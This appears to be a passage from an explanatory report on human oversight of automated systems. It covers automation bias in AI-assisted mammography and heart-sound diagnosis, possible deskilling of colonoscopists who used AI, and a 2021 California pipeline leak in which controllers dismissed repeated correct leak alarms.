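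The number of cancers such a filter would cause radiologists to miss depends heavily on its threshold. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated a filter on 114,229 past US mammograms, using a different AI model. A threshold that removed 75% of the caseload would have left 223 cancers unread, of which radiologists had caught 141. A stricter threshold that removed 36% would have left 49 unread, of which radiologists had caught 30. They estimate no net loss in cancers detected at the stricter threshold if radiologists, with fewer images to read, would find 30% of the cancers they now miss in the remaining mammograms. They chose the 30% for illustration, and no measurement supports it.

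### What the lack of randomisation leaves open

PRAIM's radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer, which disrupted the study's original design. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult images, and because colleagues in a conference couldn't easily see notes made in a different viewer. As a result, women with cancer were more likely to end up in the group without AI.

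To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group, based on which pair of radiologists read them and whether the software had classed them as normal. The correction matters a great deal. Before it, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 6.0, and the AI group had clearly more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4.

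Several checks support the adjusted result. When the researchers tested the method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, they found almost none (0.8%). Other adjustment methods gave similar results. But no adjustment can rule out the influence of unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer, such as how tired or rushed a radiologist was. Some of the authors worked for Vara, and the company monitored the software's predictions during the study, so the sites may have had closer support than an ordinary customer would.

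A higher detection rate also doesn't establish that women benefited. About six in ten of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Some women may therefore have had treatment they didn't need, and PRAIM's follow-up was too short to determine how many.

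### Sweden's randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, avoids self-selection by randomly assigning women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The readers saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, and radiologists read the images first without these marks and then with them.

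Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early, "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. The scores separated high-risk from low-risk examinations well. In the trial's first 39,996 AI-supported examinations, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, and one in about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7.

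The trial also tested how far radiologists would follow a strong suggestion. The software gave a special flag to roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false positive. Of 490 women with this flag, radiologists recalled 189, and 136 of those had cancer. They did not recall the other 61%, even though recall was the default, so the final decision was evidently theirs in practice. However, they were an experienced group, and 14 of the 16 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years.

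Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report detection in the full trial of about 106,000 women.

| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| How women entered the AI group | Radiologists chose the viewer | Random assignment |
| Radiologists per examination with AI | Two | One for scores 1–9, two for score 10 |
| Known before reading | "Normal" tag, if any | Risk score |
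| Shown after a first look | Safety-net alert | Marks, for scores 8–10 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |

MASAI's radiologists achieved this with 44% fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up, which also cover cancers the screening missed. These interval cancers, diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

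ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the interval figures as a 12% reduction. The trial doesn't establish a reduction. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is just enough to meet the trial's own goal of ruling out an increase of 20%. That is still a strong result for a procedure in which a single radiologist read 92% of the examinations in the interim analysis.

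The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening (338 against 262), but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Many of the other 65 may be cancers that a later screening would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the sensitivity figure, and two years of follow-up can't distinguish them.

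MASAI, a randomised trial, found a gain in detection similar in size to PRAIM's, which makes PRAIM's result more believable. It is weaker evidence for the second look in particular, because the Swedish radiologists were given scores, marks and a special flag while the number of readers also changed, and the effect of each can't be separated. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on the software more over time. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the software.

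### Planted errors in a reading experiment

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment that deliberately gave them some wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

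| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that exaggerated the danger. These figures compare how radiologists did after right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how well they would have done without any suggestion.

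The number of errors may explain the contrast with PRAIM and MASAI. The simulated tool was wrong 30% of the time, after a perfect start that encouraged trust. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists would be right on about 71% of the 40 mammograms. If they were equally susceptible to the errors of a tool that was wrong 1% of the time, they would be right on about 82%, and the harm would barely show in an average. They might check a more reliable tool even less, however, so the 82% figure may be slightly too high.

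The number of errors can't be the whole explanation, because PRAIM's alerts were wrong far more often than Dratsch's suggestions. About 91% of PRAIM's alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The two tools differed in how an error reached the radiologist and what happened next. Dratsch's tool answered the same question the radiologist was trying to answer. PRAIM's alert prompted a second look at one region after the radiologist had already formed a view, and a conference could still reject the result. Radiologists accepted many false alerts, but only 337 women without a cancer diagnosis were recalled after an accepted alert.

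The studies also measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy on the cases where the tool failed, as Skitka did with the 12 cockpit events. Screening studies measure results across all cases, so the cancers that software helps radiologists find can outweigh the ones it causes them to miss. The same radiologist can do better overall with the software and worse on the cases it gets wrong. A screening programme could reasonably adopt a tool because of its overall results, but a radiologist who must explain one missed cancer will be explaining a case where the tool failed, like those Dratsch planted.

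In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) gives the randomised screening evidence more weight than simulated reading experiments. That is fair when deciding whether to use such software. But the experiments are a more direct test of whether radiologists can catch its errors, since a deployment rarely reveals which errors went unnoticed.

Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. The cockpit research supports this for students, but much less clearly for experienced professionals.

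### Software as the first or second reader

Radiologists can also be too suspicious of software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each examination, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reading came from AI or another radiologist, and whether to reveal the source.

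Second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI rather than a human. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether a human or the AI had done the first reading (19.1%, against 13.6% when they didn't know). This is the opposite of automation bias, but it also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

The extra scrutiny didn't make up for the AI's false alarms. Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one. The researchers had set the AI to match the sensitivity of the human first readers, but it then wrongly flagged many more healthy breasts than they did. Second readers removed 63% of its false marks on harmless large calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, so they were better at filtering out obvious mistakes than plausible ones. They may have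 been suspicious of the AI partly because, as part of the study, they had read a summary of its common failures beforehand.

Other programmes have used software in place of a reader or as an extra one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement from the same trial. Two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, so neither could rely on them during the first reading. The AI could then send an examination to the conference even if both radiologists had passed it. This also produces a second look, but by a group, so no radiologist can dismiss the flag alone. The systematic review advises against averaging the results of such trials,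 because they were designed to answer different questions.

### Resetting the threshold on deployment

A tool can perform well on past mammograms and still perform poorly at first in a new clinic. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested Google's software on mammograms from 115,973 British women screened in 2015 and 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). In a simulation, using the software as the second reader raised cancer detection by 17.7% and cut total reading time by 32%. It also increased the number of readings needed to settle disagreements by 60%, so some of the work moved from the readers to the arbitration panel.

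The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites in London in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had chosen the software's threshold using data from 2016, and the mammograms had changed since then. After the team reset the threshold, the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, still above the human rates.

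The software could still tell cancers from healthy tissue equally well, with a standard measure of this ability at 0.98 on both the old and the new images. But its scores had shifted as a whole, so the old cut-off produced too many false alarms. A hospital that checked only the product's published accuracy would have had no warning. Equipment may be one cause. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

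The London team found the shift by comparing recall rates over about two weeks, although the rates varied a lot from week to week. Fortunately, the error caused too many recalls, which show up within days. A threshold that is too strict causes missed cancers, and with only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the London study, a modest rise in misses could go unnoticed for months.

Updates to the software raise the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the product used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. That is an improvement, but under MASAI's rules women with a score of 10 also get a second radiologist, so an update can change who receives two readings without anyone at the hospital deciding that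 it should.

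## Doctors using diagnostic software that fails or is taken away

In London, researchers comparing recall rates noticed within weeks that Google's screening software was recalling too many women. A hospital without such a team depends on the doctors who use the software to notice a problem. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors can do this, using a heart-sound classification tool that got steadily worse during a single session.

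### Heart sounds and a failing tool

The study had 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents (doctors still working under supervision) and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal, which mostly meant deciding whether there was a murmur. The software showed a picture of the sound and gave a one-word classification. The researchers told participants that the software had been 96% accurate in validation.

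In fact, the researchers had edited the software's answers so that it made more mistakes with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, where every answer was wrong, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a sign that the software had broken. Half the recordings in every block were abnormal, and the researchers had used a pilot study to make the blocks about equally difficult.

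Half the participants saw the software's answer before they listened. The other half classified each recording alone, then saw the software's answer and could change their own. The second group's first answers show how well people did without help.

| Block | Software correct | Software's errors | Participants correct with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above 60%, but below unaided accuracy |
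| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above 50%, but below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.3%, below unaided accuracy |

Unaided accuracy did not change significantly from block to block, so harder recordings or tiredness are unlikely to explain the decline. From the second block onward, participants would have done better on average by ignoring the software. In the last block, anyone who realised that the software was always wrong could have scored 100% by reversing its answers.

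Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the software had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

### Why participants doubted themselves

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants also rated their confidence in each classification and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the software. Between the first and last blocks, average confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and average trust from 3.40 to 3.03.

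Schlicker and colleagues conclude that participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the software. Among participants who classified alone first, confidence in that first answer was significantly lower by the third block, even though their first answers were as good as before. Their trust in the software was significantly lower only by the fourth block.

The evidence for this order is weak. Over the whole session the two ratings fell by almost the same amount, and trust varied much more between people, so a drop of the same size would take longer to reach statistical significance. The evidence that trust fell far too little is stronger, because average trust was still at the midpoint of the scale in a block where the software was wrong every time.

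The researchers suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the software. This is plausible, because a doctor who believes that figure has good reason to defer to the software. For example, if a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, the software is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two will disagree on about 32% of recordings, and the doctor will be wrong in 91% of those disagreements.

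If the software's accuracy then drops to 50%, the doctor and the software will disagree on 50% of recordings, and the doctor will be wrong in only 30% of those disagreements. But over ten recordings, the doctor sees only about five disagreements instead of three, which could easily result from a run of hard cases. The procedure never gave participants the correct answers, so they could not tell from a disagreement whether they or the software had made the mistake.

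The experiment has several limits. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong answers alone. Doctors in a clinic would know more about the patient, which should help them catch errors, but they would also be busier and more tired. Real faults may also be harder to notice than a fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases.

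### Recording a judgment before seeing the software's

The study tested cognitive forcing by having some participants classify each recording alone first. The German screening programme's safety net also uses this technique, which grew out of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. People who see the software's answer first tend to start from it and look for evidence that fits, an effect called anchoring. If they have already examined the evidence and recorded a view, they can compare it with the software's answer and should use that answer only to adjust their own judgment.

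Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported an early success with cognitive forcing in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), their designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary AI explanations did, but users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

Cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy on the heart sounds. In the last block, participants who recorded their own answer before seeing the software's scored 52.1%, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the software's answer first. That gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that forcing does harm. But the software was wrong on every recording in this block, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Participants who had just recorded the right answer evidently switched often enough to lower their accuracy.

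Forcing people to decide before they see the software's advice gives them an independent opinion, but no new reason to prefer it to the software's. In the German programme, the alert pointed to a region of the mammogram that the radiologist could inspect again. The heart software gave a one-word verdict, which participants could check only by replaying the same recording. How easily users can check the advice may matter more than when they see it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

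Other recent tests had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, where three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In another experiment, users who saw only part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest relied less on wrong answers than users who saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still.

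In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and then to repeat the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI tool. The tool was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The study counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. The experts' estimates improved on average with the tool, but in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the tool.

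The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the tool was right, so experts must have given up correct judgments at a higher rate when the tool was wrong. But experts' estimates can vary from one reading to the next, and the study had no second unaided round, so some of these reversals might have happened without the tool.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring by treating each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the tool's. The tool's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the tool's 40% would end up near 30%, above the 25% line. If the first estimate was right, the laboratory might run a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells and get a false negative.

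Giving the tool equal weight can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually helps. But people also give weight to bad estimates. Time pressure increased the tool's influence and made the resulting errors larger, though no more frequent. Experts who had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the tool less. The heart-sound participants' loss of confidence may therefore have made them more dependent on the software while it was failing.

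Training may not solve the problem either. Sánchez reviews a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given advice with errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice impaired physicians about equally whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert, so part of the problem may be taking advice from any source.

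### Two standards for successful oversight

Whether the heart-sound participants succeeded as a safeguard depends on the standard used. Schlicker and colleagues propose two. Under one, the person and the software together must do better than the software alone. Under the other, they must do no worse than the person alone.

In the first block, participants did not beat the software, because they overrode some of its correct answers. In the other three blocks they beat it but were less accurate than when they worked unaided. Beating the software in the last block means little, because it was always wrong there. Comparing doctors with their own unaided accuracy is the better test of a safeguard when the software fails, because a hospital could switch it off and let its doctors work alone. Comparing them with the software is more useful when it is working well and the hospital wants to know whether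 the doctor's review adds anything.

Doctors can do no worse with software than without it, yet still do worse than the software alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. When their software missed a cancer, ten British breast-screening readers had a median sensitivity of 39% with it, compared with 71% without it on the same cases. The test set was small and had an unusually high number of errors.

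*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied a stricter test by comparing each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than both when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was stronger. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no clear difference.

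Malone told MIT Sloan that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. The heart-sound experiment is a counterexample. From the second block on, participants working alone did better than the software, yet using it still made them worse. This was probably because they didn't know they were better. They had heard that the software was 96% accurate, and it had performed well at first.

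People also get worse results from a good tool by overruling it. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people underestimate accurate systems and that those responsible for a decision feel they need to contribute something. Someone who must answer for the outcome may find it hard to justify only agreeing with a machine, even when agreeing would produce the fewest errors.

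The average may be too pessimistic. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that participants typically had a single session, no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only ten studies included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

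Berger and colleagues compared people using software with whichever did better alone, the person or the software. When participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they saw explanations and also learned the correct answers, it did better by 0.30, although the interval for that estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. An explanation may be persuasive whether or not the answer is right, so people need to see some outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. No study in the set randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the result.

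The heart-sound participants had no such feedback, and doctors often have little. Some workplaces create feedback artificially, as airports do by planting test images among real baggage X-rays.

### Colonoscopy on days without the software

If doctors can't reliably correct failing software, a hospital could turn it off, but that helps only if they can still do the job without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies had become worse at doing them without it.

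In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues used past records to compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get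 used to it.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the additional growths they missed were probably less dangerous ones.

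Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI support. But several other explanations are possible.

- **Patients and workload.** Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and busier doctors may have been less careful.
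- **Regression to the mean.** The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. If their rates had been unusually high by chance, they would probably have dropped anyway.
- **A few doctors.** Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group, and only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, although most of the doctors did have a lower rate afterwards.
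- **Habit instead of skill.** Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed how they worked.

In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a higher rate than without it but, puzzlingly, lower than before it was introduced. A change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without the software, which then made up part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favor the explanation that using the software made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. In that case, trials that compare AI with the same doctors working unaided may exaggerate its benefit. The study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the software, which could have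 helped distinguish between these explanations.

### Later evidence on loss of skill

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates in the table cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

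| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before they had used it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is narrow enough that a lasting decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

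Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, where some of the Polish decline may have occurred.

In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without the software did not decline, but doctors may have improved with practice over that time. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in examinations without the software, with a cancer rate more than twice as high. The letter attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Because the study was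 observational, the patients examined without the software may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

Budzyń and colleagues have since described their work as hypothesis-generating, and Sánchez likewise treats it as an early signal. Those descriptions seem right, because the evidence justifies checking whether doctors lose their skills but doesn't establish that they do.

### What a hospital can ask of the doctor

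AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes the clinician who reviews AI output as the "final filter" and warns that people do not always review it effectively. When the software fails, the doctor has to notice the failure and then work well without the software. The heart-sound experiment is fairly strong evidence against relying on doctors to notice the failure, at least when they get no feedback. The colonoscopy studies leave doubt about whether doctors work well without the software.

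If doctors' unaided skill does decline, the standard that a doctor with software should do no worse than the doctor alone becomes easier to meet, even as patients receive worse care. The Polish doctors using AI met this standard when compared with their own unaided work in the same months, but their detection rate was lower than before the software arrived. A hospital therefore needs to record its doctors' performance before it introduces a tool.

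In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software off. They argue that doctors who no longer have to watch for every growth may use their attention better elsewhere, and that this is unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the software fails. Practicing on simulated cases avoids depriving real patients of whatever benefit the software provides.

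Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share accountability for failures, since they can compare results across many patients, while a doctor sees patients one at a time. It is fair to ask a doctor why they accepted a wrong answer if evidence in that case contradicted it. But most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice the software's decline even over 40 cases in one sitting. Holding a doctor responsible for detecting the same decline over weeks of ordinary work would give them a duty they have little chance of fulfilling.

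## A pipeline leak taken for a series of false alarms

In the heart-sound experiment, participants kept relying on software that was failing. Controllers of an oil pipeline off the coast of California made the opposite mistake on 1 and 2 October 2021. Their leak detection software correctly reported a leak eight times in a little over 13 hours, and they started pumping oil again after each of the first seven alarms. An estimated 588 barrels (about 25,000 gallons) leaked into San Pedro Bay, near Huntington Beach. The damage, including the clean-up, cost about $160 million.

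The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the night of the leak in *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024). The 17-mile pipeline carried crude oil from Platform Elly to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across it in high winds, and nobody told the operator, Beta Offshore. A crack grew in the damaged section until the pipe failed almost nine months later.

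### How the software detected leaks

The leak detection system responded to trouble in two ways. If the pressure dropped abnormally low, it stopped every pump in less than five seconds without waiting for anyone's approval. It also compared the volumes of oil at the two ends of the line, which can reveal smaller leaks, and raised an alarm for the controller to act on. It repeatedly read the meters and worked out how much oil was unaccounted for:

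missing oil = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in oil stored along the way

The calculation allowed for the level of a storage tank on shore and for changes in temperature and pressure. Random meter errors tend to cancel out over many readings, but a leak makes the running total grow steadily. The software raised an alarm when the discrepancy passed a short-term or long-term limit. Controllers could also watch figures called lambdas, which rise as a leak becomes more likely.

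The software estimated the location of a leak from only two pressure meters, one at each end of the line. According to Beta's spill plan, it could locate a leak of more than 20% of the flow to within 5% of the distance from the nearest meters, and it was less accurate for smaller leaks. That night it placed the leak at "Mile 0", where the pipeline leaves the platform, but the leak was on the seabed under the bay.

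### Eight alarms in one night

Beta's procedures required the same response to every leak alarm. The *Notice of Probable Violation* (2023) from PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, quotes an instruction to "immediately shut down the pipeline" and call the supervisor after a leak warning. A separate emergency procedure, partly in bold red letters, told staff to isolate the line by closing valves at three locations. The table shows what staff did instead, with times from the NTSB report.

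| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | Pump restarted | What staff tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:10 p.m. | 5:10 p.m. | 5:40 p.m. | Letting the line settle |
| 5:52 p.m. | 5:53 p.m. | 7:03 p.m. | Looking for oil at the platform |
| 7:15 p.m. | 7:42 p.m. | 8:29 p.m. | Rebooting the leak detection system |
| 8:39 p.m. | 8:43 p.m. | 9:12 p.m. | Switching to another flow meter |
| 9:23 p.m. | 9:24 p.m. | 9:44 p.m. | Checking meters and valves on the platform |
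| 10:01 p.m. | 10:33 p.m. | 11:15 p.m. | Stopping and restarting the pump |
| 11:30 p.m. | About 2:20 a.m. | 5:11 a.m. | Measuring the loss by hand, then searching by boat in the dark |
| 5:28 a.m. | 6:04 a.m. | Not restarted | Searching by boat in daylight |

Ten minutes before the first alarm, staff had finished repairing a tank that separates water from the oil coming out of the wells. While the tank was faulty, the mixture in the pipeline was about 50% water instead of the usual 0.5%. The control room had also received alarms all day for lost communication with the pump station, including six in one two-hour period. The day-shift and night-shift controllers, working together, assumed the extra water had caused a false alarm. They left one pump running for an hour, but saw the lambdas rise during that time and stopped the pump to let the line settle.

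When the alarm returned, the night-shift controller took over the console and asked for a check of the platform. A field operator looked over the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to the waterline and found no oil. After the third alarm, three hours after the first, the controller notified the on-duty supervisor. They called in the pipeline superintendent, who went to the pump station and rebooted the leak detection system. That cleared the alarm, but it returned ten minutes after pumping resumed. The controller then switched flow meters in case one was faulty, but the alarm returned.

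After the seventh alarm, the controller and the superintendent measured the loss by hand. For two hours they kept a pump running and compared the meters at the two ends of the pipeline every 30 minutes. Each hour, about 16 to 20 more barrels went in than came out. The controller stopped the pump, and Beta sent a boat to search the water above the pipeline. Its crew looked for oil with a spotlight and flashlights, tried to smell it, and reported at 5:10 a.m. that they had found nothing. The controller restarted a pump one minute later.

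The day-shift controller came back on duty after the eighth alarm, stopped the pump and asked for another search in daylight. The boat set out at about 7:10 a.m., and within an hour its crew reported a sheen 1.5 miles long. Staff closed the valves only after that report, at about 8:15 a.m. Based on the NTSB's times, a pump ran for about 7 of the 14 hours between the first alarm and the last shutdown.

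### Why the controllers did not believe the alarm

The controllers responded to the alarms and spent the night looking for the cause, so this was not simple alert fatigue. But they looked mainly for an equipment fault, and they had reasons to expect one. The NTSB lists the excess water, the wrong location and the frequent communication alarms as the factors that misled them.

The wrong location did particular harm because staff could check it. Finding no oil at the platform rules out a leak only at the platform, but to staff who believe that any leak must be there, it also seems to show that the alarm is false. They might have discounted the location if they had known how poorly the software could locate a small leak.

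The alarm's behaviour was ambiguous too. It came back within 10 to 17 minutes of each of the seven restarts, as it would with a real leak. But starting a pump also upsets the readings for a few minutes, because the oil takes time to begin flowing out at the far end. A controller who suspected the software could see the same pattern as evidence of a software fault. Restarting the pump couldn't show whether the leak was real, and each restart sent more oil towards it.

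Rebooting the system made a temporary software error less likely, and switching meters made a faulty meter less likely. Each time a remedy failed, the controllers should have considered a real leak more likely, but they moved on to the next possible fault. The excess water was a convenient explanation because they could apply it to almost any odd reading, and they told investigators they had done so throughout the night.

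The manual test was the best evidence they had, since it bypassed the software's algorithm, but its result may still have looked inconclusive. Beta's procedure for the test allowed a difference of up to 5% over one hour, and a loss of 16 to 20 barrels would exceed that only if the line was carrying less than about 320 to 400 barrels an hour. However, that procedure reserved the test for a breakdown in communications, which had not happened, and the emergency procedure required a shutdown if staff even suspected a leak.

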